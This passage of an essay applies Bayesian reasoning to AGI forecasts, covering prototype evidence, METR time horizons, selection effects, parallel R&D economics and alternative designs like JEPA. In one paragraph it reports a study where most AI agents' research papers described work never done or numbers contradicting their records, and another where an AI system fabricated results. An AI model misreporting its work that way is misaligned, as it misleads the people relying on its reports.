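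The chance that a dead-end design produces a working prototype (0.4) matters more than the chance that an extendable design does (0.8). Even if an extendable design were certain to produce one, a success would raise her estimate to only 38%. But if a dead-end design had just a 5% chance of producing one, a success would raise her estimate to 80%, and if it had a 70% chance, to 22%. An impressive demonstration can therefore be weak evidence if a dead-end design could have produced it almost as easily.

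Now suppose the laboratory makes five attempts and shows only the best. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, if the design can be extended, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so her credence rises to just 21%. She would learn far more from knowing how many of the five attempts had worked.

| Successes out of five | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
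|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/243 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2/81 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4/27 | 4% |
| 3 | 8/9 | 18% |
| 4 | 16/3 | 57% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% |

The same video could come from a laboratory in the second row or the last. If she doesn't know whether the laboratory tried once or five times, and considers both equally likely, a success should bring her to about 25%. (The table treats the attempts as independent. Five attempts by one team with the same code are not, so the real figures would be less extreme.)

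Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects and writes them up. Three of the system's papers went to reviewers at a conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by Nature. Someone who heard only about the accepted paper would be looking at the best of three, which gives an estimate of 24% on the forecaster's numbers. Counting the two misses as well lowers the estimate to 5%. A careful reader would also want to know how many papers the system wrote before anyone chose the three.

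### The first-step fallacy

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organizers had picked sentences to suit it. They thought machine translation could be solved within three to five years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on translation, concluded by 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was "The box was in the pen". To translate "pen" correctly, a program has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens but can fit inside a child's playpen.

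The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that AI research has moved along a continuum since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards the goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists it first among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, and describes it as the mistake of placing narrow intelligence on a continuum with general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps of this kind. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle to this assumed progress was always common sense.

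On this view, a prototype is equally likely to work whether or not its approach can lead to general AI, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 20%. History gives this view some support. Logic programs in the 1960s and expert systems in the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, worked on small problems but failed when people tried to extend them.

The monkey story, however, assumes what Dreyfus wanted to prove, because everyone knows that trees don't reach the moon, but nobody knew in advance which AI designs would stall. Mitchell's history includes Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network that people first overestimated and then underestimated. In 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see and write. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such perceptrons could solve only very limited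 kinds of problems, and interest fell away. Dismissing the perceptron would have seemed right for about fifty years, but it was a precursor of the deep networks behind today's language models, which do write.

Machine translation also eventually worked, through neural networks rather than longer lists of grammar rules. In 2021 Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and they came with ChatGPT the following year. The fallacy is a good reason to set the 0.4 higher than enthusiasts would, but not a reason to treat a success as uninformative.

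### A point on a curve

People who expect current methods to reach AGI usually base their case on a series of models rather than one prototype. Each model does better than the last as developers add computing power, data and better algorithms. With the whole series, people can measure how fast the models improve, but from a single model they can only guess how far it is from the goal.

OpenAI recently published such a series for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. It measured each model's log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't seen before. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to the data. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The acceleration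 favours the optimists, but it also shows the risk of extrapolating, since a forecaster who had extended the first line would have badly underestimated the recent fall.

A smooth curve should raise the forecaster's credence, though slowly, because a dead-end design also improves smoothly until it stalls. Suppose an extendable design always manages the next doubling of some measure of ability, while a dead-end design has a 10% chance of stalling at each one. A single doubling then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, which moves her only from 20% to 22%. But the doublings add up:

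| Doublings without a stall | Credence that the design can be extended |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 67% |

She could object that the monkey also climbs steadily until it runs out of tree. That is true, and the table allows for steady progress that later stops. But if progress has continued through twenty doublings, the limit would have to be very high.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whether the curve measures the right thing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one unit always stands for the same increase. A higher score is some evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. On a test of finding scientific breakthroughs, the first success might matter enormously and later gains hardly at all, while on another test the last few points might matter most. If Lewis is right, a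 forecaster can still learn from the fact that models keep improving, but she can't tell from the curve how much more improvement is needed.

### From prototype to product

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the military university in Munich got a van to drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995, another of their cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic, controlling its own steering and speed for about 95% of the distance. A human still had to step in every 9 kilometres on average, while American drivers have a crash serious enough for a police report only about once in 800,000 kilometres. Not every intervention prevented a crash, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the work clearly remained, even though the car looked nearly finished.

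Mitchell collects the promises that followed two decades later. The Guardian told readers in 2015 that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars by then, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year. None of this happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 33 years after the van on the autobahn. By the spring of 2025, it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites self-driving cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers.

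The 1987 van was evidence that cars could drive themselves, but anyone who took it as evidence that they soon would was wrong by decades. Likewise, the forecaster's 33% after a successful prototype is her credence that the design can be extended at all, however long that takes. If she thinks half of all extendable designs take more than ten years to get from prototype to product, her credence in AGI from this design within ten years is about 17%.

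Better statistics are available for factories than for cars. Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers of RAND examined 44 chemical and other process plants, many of them the first of their kind, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). The cost estimates companies made while a process was still in research averaged about half the final cost. Many of the plants also produced much less than planned. Each step not yet proven at commercial scale lowered output in the second half-year of operation by about ten percentage points of design capacity. Handling solids instead of liquids and gases lowered it by about another eighteen points.

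The estimate should account for the number of steps the prototype left out. A plant with three unproven steps is likely to lose about 30 points, however well its pilot worked. For general AI, the unproven steps might be remembering what happened last month, working for weeks without supervision, and handling physical objects.

Software is easier to scale up than a refinery, because once a model works for one user, the developer can copy it for a million others without building larger vessels. But the RAND sample makes prototypes look more promising than they are, because it includes only plants that companies went on to build. It leaves out processes that worked in the laboratory but that nobody took further, just as a laboratory's video leaves out failed attempts.

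### GPT-4 as an "early" AGI

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., March 2023) describes several months of tests on an early version of GPT-4 by a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The team gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields. They found its performance "strikingly close to human-level" and thought it fair to call the model an early but "still incomplete" AGI. They also looked for weaknesses, and found that GPT-4 often got a sum of two products wrong when it had to answer immediately. When they told it to write down the intermediate steps, it was right every time for numbers up to 40 and 90% of the time for numbers up to 200. They took this as a sign that it couldn't plan ahead, and thought that AGI might need a paradigm beyond predicting the next word.

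Gary Marcus replied almost immediately in *The Sparks of AGI?*, calling the claim silly because it was open to any interpretation and asking whether a calculator might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. He saw the same strengths and weaknesses as before, since GPT-4 still made things up, was unreliable and couldn't plan complex tasks. His more serious complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

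Both sides accepted what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about how probable it was if the design was a dead end. Bubeck and colleagues emphasized the variety of the tasks, since a system without any general ability would surely have failed somewhere in law, medicine or programming. Marcus thought a system that had read most of the internet might do well on many of these tasks by recall. One task, for example, was to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that proof is in many textbooks. If the forecaster suspects this kind of recall and raises her probability of GPT-4's success given a dead end from 0.4 to 0.75, that success raises her estimate only from 20% to 21%, no further than the best of five did.

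The next three years produced evidence for both sides. Models trained to reason step by step overcame the arithmetic problem and much of the planning problem, and their descendants now do research-level mathematics. That is hard to explain if GPT-4 was no progress toward general AI. Developers achieved this largely by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that pass a check. This goes beyond next-word prediction, so whether they extended GPT-4's design or changed it is partly a matter of definition. Marcus's complaint about made-up results has also held up better than his critics might have expected.

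For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished research ideas and the conditions a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine leading AI agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent never did or numbers that contradicted its records.

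### Time horizons in 2026

The most discussed trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizons, which the AI 2027 timelines model also used. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to find each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

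*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that it wouldn't hold, because the speed came from developers moving their spending to reinforcement learning, and growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of that spending. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

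The rate at which time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include the uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

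Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's complaint about scales. It also makes recent progress look better, because the best models passed the easy range long ago.

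Test results can also overstate how well a system will do at a job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from other test scores, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. But even a gap a third as large would resemble the one between Dickmanns's test drives and a taxi service.

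### Checkable and open-ended work

Researchers can easily train a model on tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones, where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. If they are right, the performance curves measure one kind of ability and provide little evidence about the rest.

Their team tested this using what they call shadow evaluation. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's research question to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The original authors then graded the system's papers. According to Huxiu, the system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications. But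 the original authors gave its two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system had settled on a hypothesis too early, hadn't backtracked when a method failed, and had left much of its time and budget unused.

Other tests showed a similar pattern. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a study with 936 AI agents in which blinded raters scored the agents' papers higher than recent papers by people on rigour, but lower on novelty and significance.

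*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) fits this pattern less well. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. A computer can't mark most of them, so people judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on only 2.5% of projects. Later models have done better, so AI progress isn't confined to work that a computer can mark. But these projects come with a client's brief, so they don't test whether an AI can decide what is worth doing, as a researcher must.

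In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because models can improve at both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. But a single low grade isn't enough to tell a two-year delay from a permanent obstacle. That requires repeating the same test with later models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

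Some results would separate the two readings much better than others. In the table, the forecaster again starts at 20%, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if the design can be extended | Probability if it can't | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another record on checkable tasks | 0.95 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Within two years, agents write papers that satisfy the original authors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
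| After two years, they still can't | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10% |

New records on checkable tasks should barely change the estimate, because both sides expect them. Counting each one as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be a serious mistake. Ten of them would take a forecaster from 20% to 99.6%, even though all ten might have the same explanation, which is that developers can train on any task a computer can mark.

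She would learn more from tasks that someone other than the developer chose, that can't have been in the training data, and for which every attempt counts. Welleck's test has all three features. It would also be informative if a model trained only on checkable tasks improved by the same amount on open-ended ones, or if the horizons that OpenAI and Google find in their own work rose as fast as METR's.

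The absence of an expected result can also be informative, if someone has said beforehand what to look for. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the 185 days of 2024 but not a great leap, so he could count it against those arguments.

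### Updates that a forecaster can foresee

Many people become more impressed with AI every time a new model comes out, even though they knew it was coming and would be better. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that this is often a mistake. He was writing about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to the difficulty of building general AI.

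With the original numbers, the prototype has a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48% chance of success. The forecaster expects to be at 33% in that case and at 8% otherwise, and

0.48 × 33% + 0.52 × 8% ≈ 20%,

which is where she is now. Suppose that she instead says three things: she is at 20% today, she is 95% sure that the prototype will work, and she will go to 33% when it does. These don't fit together. Even if a failure took her to zero, her average future credence would be 0.95 × 33%, or about 32%, so she should be at 32% already. If she insists on 20%, a success that she was 95% sure of can bring her to 21% at most.

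Carlsmith stresses that the direction of an update can be predictable, even though the average update must be zero. Suppose someone has 20% credence that a design can be extended, and the prototype succeeds with probability 0.98 if it can and 0.88 if it can't. Her credence then has a 90% chance of rising to about 22% and a 10% chance of falling to 4%. She can be nearly sure of a small rise because the small chance of a large fall balances it.

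The same arithmetic limits how likely a credence is to rise by a given factor. Nobody should think their credence has more than a 50% chance of later doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. A sceptic who puts AGI by 2035 at 1% must be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. If seeing a model do a month of a scientist's work unaided would raise the sceptic's credence to 10%, and the sceptic gives such a model a 30% chance of appearing, the credence should already be at least 3%.

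Carlsmith found this error in his own work. In a report that Yudkowsky criticized for multiplying too many steps, Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive by then. Those estimates implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrived. When he imagined standing in front of such a machine, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he decided that 5% was too low.

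Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest this error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January forecast for the end of the year already looked much too conservative. One such miss is weak evidence, since even a perfectly calibrated person is sometimes unlucky, but the "again" in the title means she had underestimated capabilities before, which suggests that she should have started higher.

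But the forecaster shouldn't adjust her estimate in advance for every reaction she can foresee. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board. They have no reason to raise their estimate beforehand, because their fear won't be evidence that the plane will crash. A polished product launch can affect people similarly. The forecaster can protect herself by writing down her 0.8 and 0.4 before the launch and asking afterwards how many attempts the company made.

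## How much untried designs should add

A prototype is evidence about its own design, but developers may reach general AI with a design other than today's leading one, a large language model with further training. The alternative may exist as a small prototype, a research paper or only an idea. Because it could work even if language models stall, a forecaster should add some probability for it. How much to add depends on how rare workable designs are, and on whether the problem that stops language models would also stop the alternatives.

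### What brains and evolution prove

The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible. Evolution seems to prove more, because it produced the brain without a plan. Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that engineers should therefore expect to succeed before long. He drew an analogy with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

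*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. People on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, as would people in a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Because this observation is certain in both cases, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't show whether evolving intelligence is easy or hard. The paper calls this an observation selection effect.

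This conclusion depends on how people should count their own existence as evidence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms on heads and had a 1% chance of it on tails, so you should be 99% sure of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so you stay at 50%.

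The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since far more people like us exist if it evolves often. Someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence isn't extremely hard, even if all their other evidence favours "hard" by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will object to learning so much from so little. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist. A forecaster who finds this unacceptable has to look at what else evolved.

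The selection effect doesn't apply to some of that evidence. Our existence guarantees that every step human intelligence required happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal was therefore probably not a fluke.

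Flukes could still have occurred before and after these lines split. Nervous systems evolved only once, before the split, so they could have been extraordinarily unlikely. No other line has reached human-level intelligence since, though humans may have prevented that by getting there first. An octopus's brain might also be like a chess program, which is very good at what it does but can't be extended to much else.

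The timing of evolution provides further evidence. A "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Humans appeared with roughly a fifth of the Earth's habitable period left. If n hard steps all happened within that period, the chance that they finished at least that early is 0.8ⁿ. This is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty, so there were probably only a few. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare, because the timing limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each was.

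The selection effect matters most for forecasts in which developers repeat evolution's search. Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computing done by nervous systems on one planet. If intelligence evolves on only one such planet in a million, a developer who repeated the search should expect to need about a million times as much computing. The effect matters less for designs that start from what evolution has already produced, because they don't need to repeat whatever luck produced the first brain. Neuroscientists can study a working brain, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

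### Several routes and one obstacle

Suppose a forecaster thinks that three designs have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of leading to AGI by some date. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%,

so the two weaker designs add 20 percentage points to the strongest one.

But the same obstacle might block all three. They might all need a way of learning from few examples that nobody has found, or investors might stop paying for large data centres. Suppose such an obstacle has a 40% probability, and each design's own chance is still 30%, 20% or 10%. Without the obstacle, their chances must then be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, because 0.6 × 1/2 is 30%, and so on. The chance that at least one works is

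0.6 × (1 − 1/2 × 2/3 × 5/6) ≈ 43%.

The obstacle makes a larger difference once a design has failed, because the failure raises its probability.

| | Independent designs | Possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 50% | 43% |
| After the 30% design fails | 28% | 19% |
| After the 20% design fails too | 10% | 6% |

If the forecaster has no idea how the designs are connected, the initial figure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 30% if the weaker designs work only when the strongest one does, and 60% if no two of them can both work.

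Assuming independence also makes it easy to reach almost any total by listing more designs, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. A hundred independent designs with a 5% chance each would give a 99% chance that at least one works. But if there is a 40% chance that an obstacle blocks them all, the total can't exceed 60%, however long the list.

### When backing several designs pays

In the Second World War, American officials supported five ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, and that they took four of them into production. The ranking of the five by how promising they seemed changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, both ways of separating the useful kind of uranium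 from the rest. Officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942 because they could not get the method to work. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

If officials had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again almost a year later. But centrifuges eventually became the preferred method of poorer countries. A design can miss a deadline and still work, so a forecaster should attach a date to each design's probability. The five methods also shared a possible obstacle, since none of them could have produced enough material in time if a bomb had needed many tons of it.

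The economist Richard Nelson worked out when paying for several designs makes sense. In his 1961 example, an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design then has a 40% chance of turning out to be easy to finish, which takes another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of turning out to be hard, which takes $100 million and 50 months. With several prototypes, the air force finishes an easy one if there is one. Nelson didn't consider building prototypes in sequence until one turns out to be easy, so Scherer adds that option. The last column counts each month of waiting as a cost of $1 million.

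| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

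A second prototype saves both time and money, because the chance of avoiding a hard design is worth more than the extra $10 million. Building three at once is best if saving a month is worth $1 million, but building them one after another is better if it is worth less than about $500,000. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), an earlier RAND memorandum, concluded that backing several designs is most clearly worthwhile when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

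These figures assume that the prototypes are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance of a flaw that makes every design hard to finish, while each design still has a 40% chance of being easy. Building two prototypes at once then costs $93.3 million and takes 54 months. The second prototype no longer pays for itself, but it may still be worth building because the air force gets its aircraft four months sooner for an extra $3.3 million.

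Scherer also worked out how to schedule projects that are each unlikely to succeed. If each has a 5% chance and a developer wants a 95% chance that at least one works, the cheapest plan over six periods is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, stopping at the first success. Starting small saves money because an early success makes the remaining projects unnecessary. But if the projects may share an obstacle, a developer whose 21 projects in the first three periods have all failed should look for it before paying for the other 39.

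AI developers meet two of Nelson's conditions, since the advance they seek is large and they disagree about which design is best. Another condition, that prototypes are cheap, holds only if a small training run shows how a design would do in a large one. MIT FutureTech found that most efficiency gains came from innovations that save more in larger runs, which suggests that small tests can miss some of the best designs.

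### Whether current methods are enough

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot presents this as growing doubt among researchers that more computing power and data will be enough. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the 475 participants were academics and 19% were corporate researchers, and about a fifth of all participants were students. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people.

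Like the results of Gasarch's poll on P versus NP, the 76% is a share of people, not a probability, so everyone who answered "unlikely" could still have given current approaches a 30% chance.

About 62% of the respondents who answered also thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that programs apply explicit rules to explicit concepts. Since then, language models have reached research-level mathematics mainly through more training, with symbolic tools such as proof checkers in a supporting role. That counts against the respondents' view of reasoning. According to The Decoder, their panel listed the inability to learn continuously among AI systems' shortcomings, and that criticism has held up better.

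A month after that survey, RAND published *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, which made a similar case against relying on ever larger language models. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's reasons were that models were confident when wrong, that they relied on memorization and failed when someone rephrased a simple problem, that good training text was finite, and that the energy was becoming too expensive. RAND recommended a portfolio of approaches, including neural networks with physical laws built in and computers that work more like brains.

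The claim about memorization now looks weakest. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions, and it could hardly have memorized them. A shortage of text did not stop progress either, since OpenAI's models began to improve at prediction much faster in February 2026. Welleck's test of AI agents showed that the complaint about confident errors is still correct. RAND's argument for a portfolio doesn't need all four reasons to be correct. Nelson's example shows that a second design can be worth paying for even when the first has a good chance of working.

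Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, has the best-known alternative. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, instead of every word or pixel. To predict a video of a tree in the wind, for example, it wouldn't have to guess where each leaf goes. An agent could try out actions in this world model before choosing one. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

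Experiments give LeCun's criticism partial support. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity, so predicting text can produce a simple world model. In a later study, models gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York City, but their internal maps contained nonsensical routes. A model can therefore give good directions for familiar trips without having an accurate map, and the map's errors would matter most when a driver has to leave the usual route.

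Sarma and colleagues set out both LeCun's case and the opposing one, that scaling with incremental changes is enough. Performance has improved predictably as computing power and data grew by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has given a principled reason why this should stop at a particular size. Developers can generate artificial training data when text runs short, let models use tools, and improve the architecture as they go. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train, if those models also do well on tasks unlike anything in their training.

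By late 2026, results in mathematics, coding and unfamiliar games had supported this side. It was still unclear whether more of the same would produce good judgement on open-ended research, or learning that continues after training. Demis Hassabis, whose company builds some of the leading language models, told an interviewer in 2026 that there was roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. In October he forecast AGI in two to three years, which is consistent with that estimate if he expects someone to find any missing idea quickly. A person can therefore doubt that current methods are enough and still expect AGI soon.

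The dispute is also partly about words. An optimist who expects "incremental changes" and a sceptic who expects a new kind of memory may be predicting the same machine. A forecaster who wants to combine the two possibilities has to decide which changes count as a new design, then calculate

total credence = L + (1 − L) × A,

where L is the credence that current methods lead to AGI by some date, and A is the credence that an alternative does if they don't. With A at 20%, alternatives add 10 percentage points for someone who puts L at 50%, and 16 points for someone who puts it at 20%. People who are confident in language models therefore have less reason to care about the alternatives. The value of A has to allow for shared obstacles, as in the 19% above.

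### Designs that exist only on paper

Investors have put a lot of money into alternatives. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion without any plans for revenue. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar sum in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn entirely from experience, without imitating people. Investors could fund these designs even if they thought each would probably fail, because an investment that returns 50 times the stake if it succeeds breaks even at a 2% chance of success.

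A persuasive argument for an untested design is weak evidence, because nearly everyone who proposes a design has one. The flaws usually show up later, as Szilard and Fermi found with their plan to use water in a reactor. A forecaster could start by estimating how often proposals of this kind lead to a working prototype, and how often such prototypes can be extended. If the estimates are one in ten and one in three, a design that exists only on paper deserves a probability of about 3%, or less if the deadline is within a few years.

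A single design can deserve a low probability of success even when the search as a whole deserves a high one. Scherer notes that in 1934, during the search that led to nylon, DuPont chemists made 81 related compounds and took five into further experiments. Before the tests, someone with no reason to favor one compound over another should have given each about a 6% chance of being among the five. Similarly, a low credence in LeCun's design or in Silver's is compatible with a much higher credence that some alternative will work, including one nobody has thought of yet.

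A prototype of an alternative design favours that design only if it does something the leading design can't. Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic reasoning because its co-founder Yuan Cao doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas. The company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet for 3D printing by borrowing the structure of a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at the publication Transformer then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model. It produced a similar design that looked passable to them. They aren't engineers, but if both kinds of system can produce such a result, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely favours either design.

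Alternatives also differ in how much they share with language models. World models and Silver's systems are large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of experience. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and they will need far more data to improve as language models did. Suitable data is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If language models stall because large neural networks learn too inefficiently, these designs will probably stall too. Symbolic systems are less likely to fail for that reason, but they have a worse record, which includes the expert systems of the 1980s.

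### AI that tests AI designs

AI systems may soon make alternatives much cheaper to test, which would justify trying more designs. In Nelson's example, where each month of delay costs $1 million, cutting the cost of a prototype from $10 million to $1 million would raise the best number to build at once from three to seven. With the 40% chance of a flaw shared by all the designs, the best number would rise only from two to four.

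The system that Kapoor and colleagues tested in 2026 was good at running experiments but poor at changing its approach. An AI like that can lower the cost of testing a person's idea but may be poor at choosing which idea to test. It also doesn't reduce the computing power an experiment needs, so designs that show their strengths only in very large training runs would remain expensive to test.

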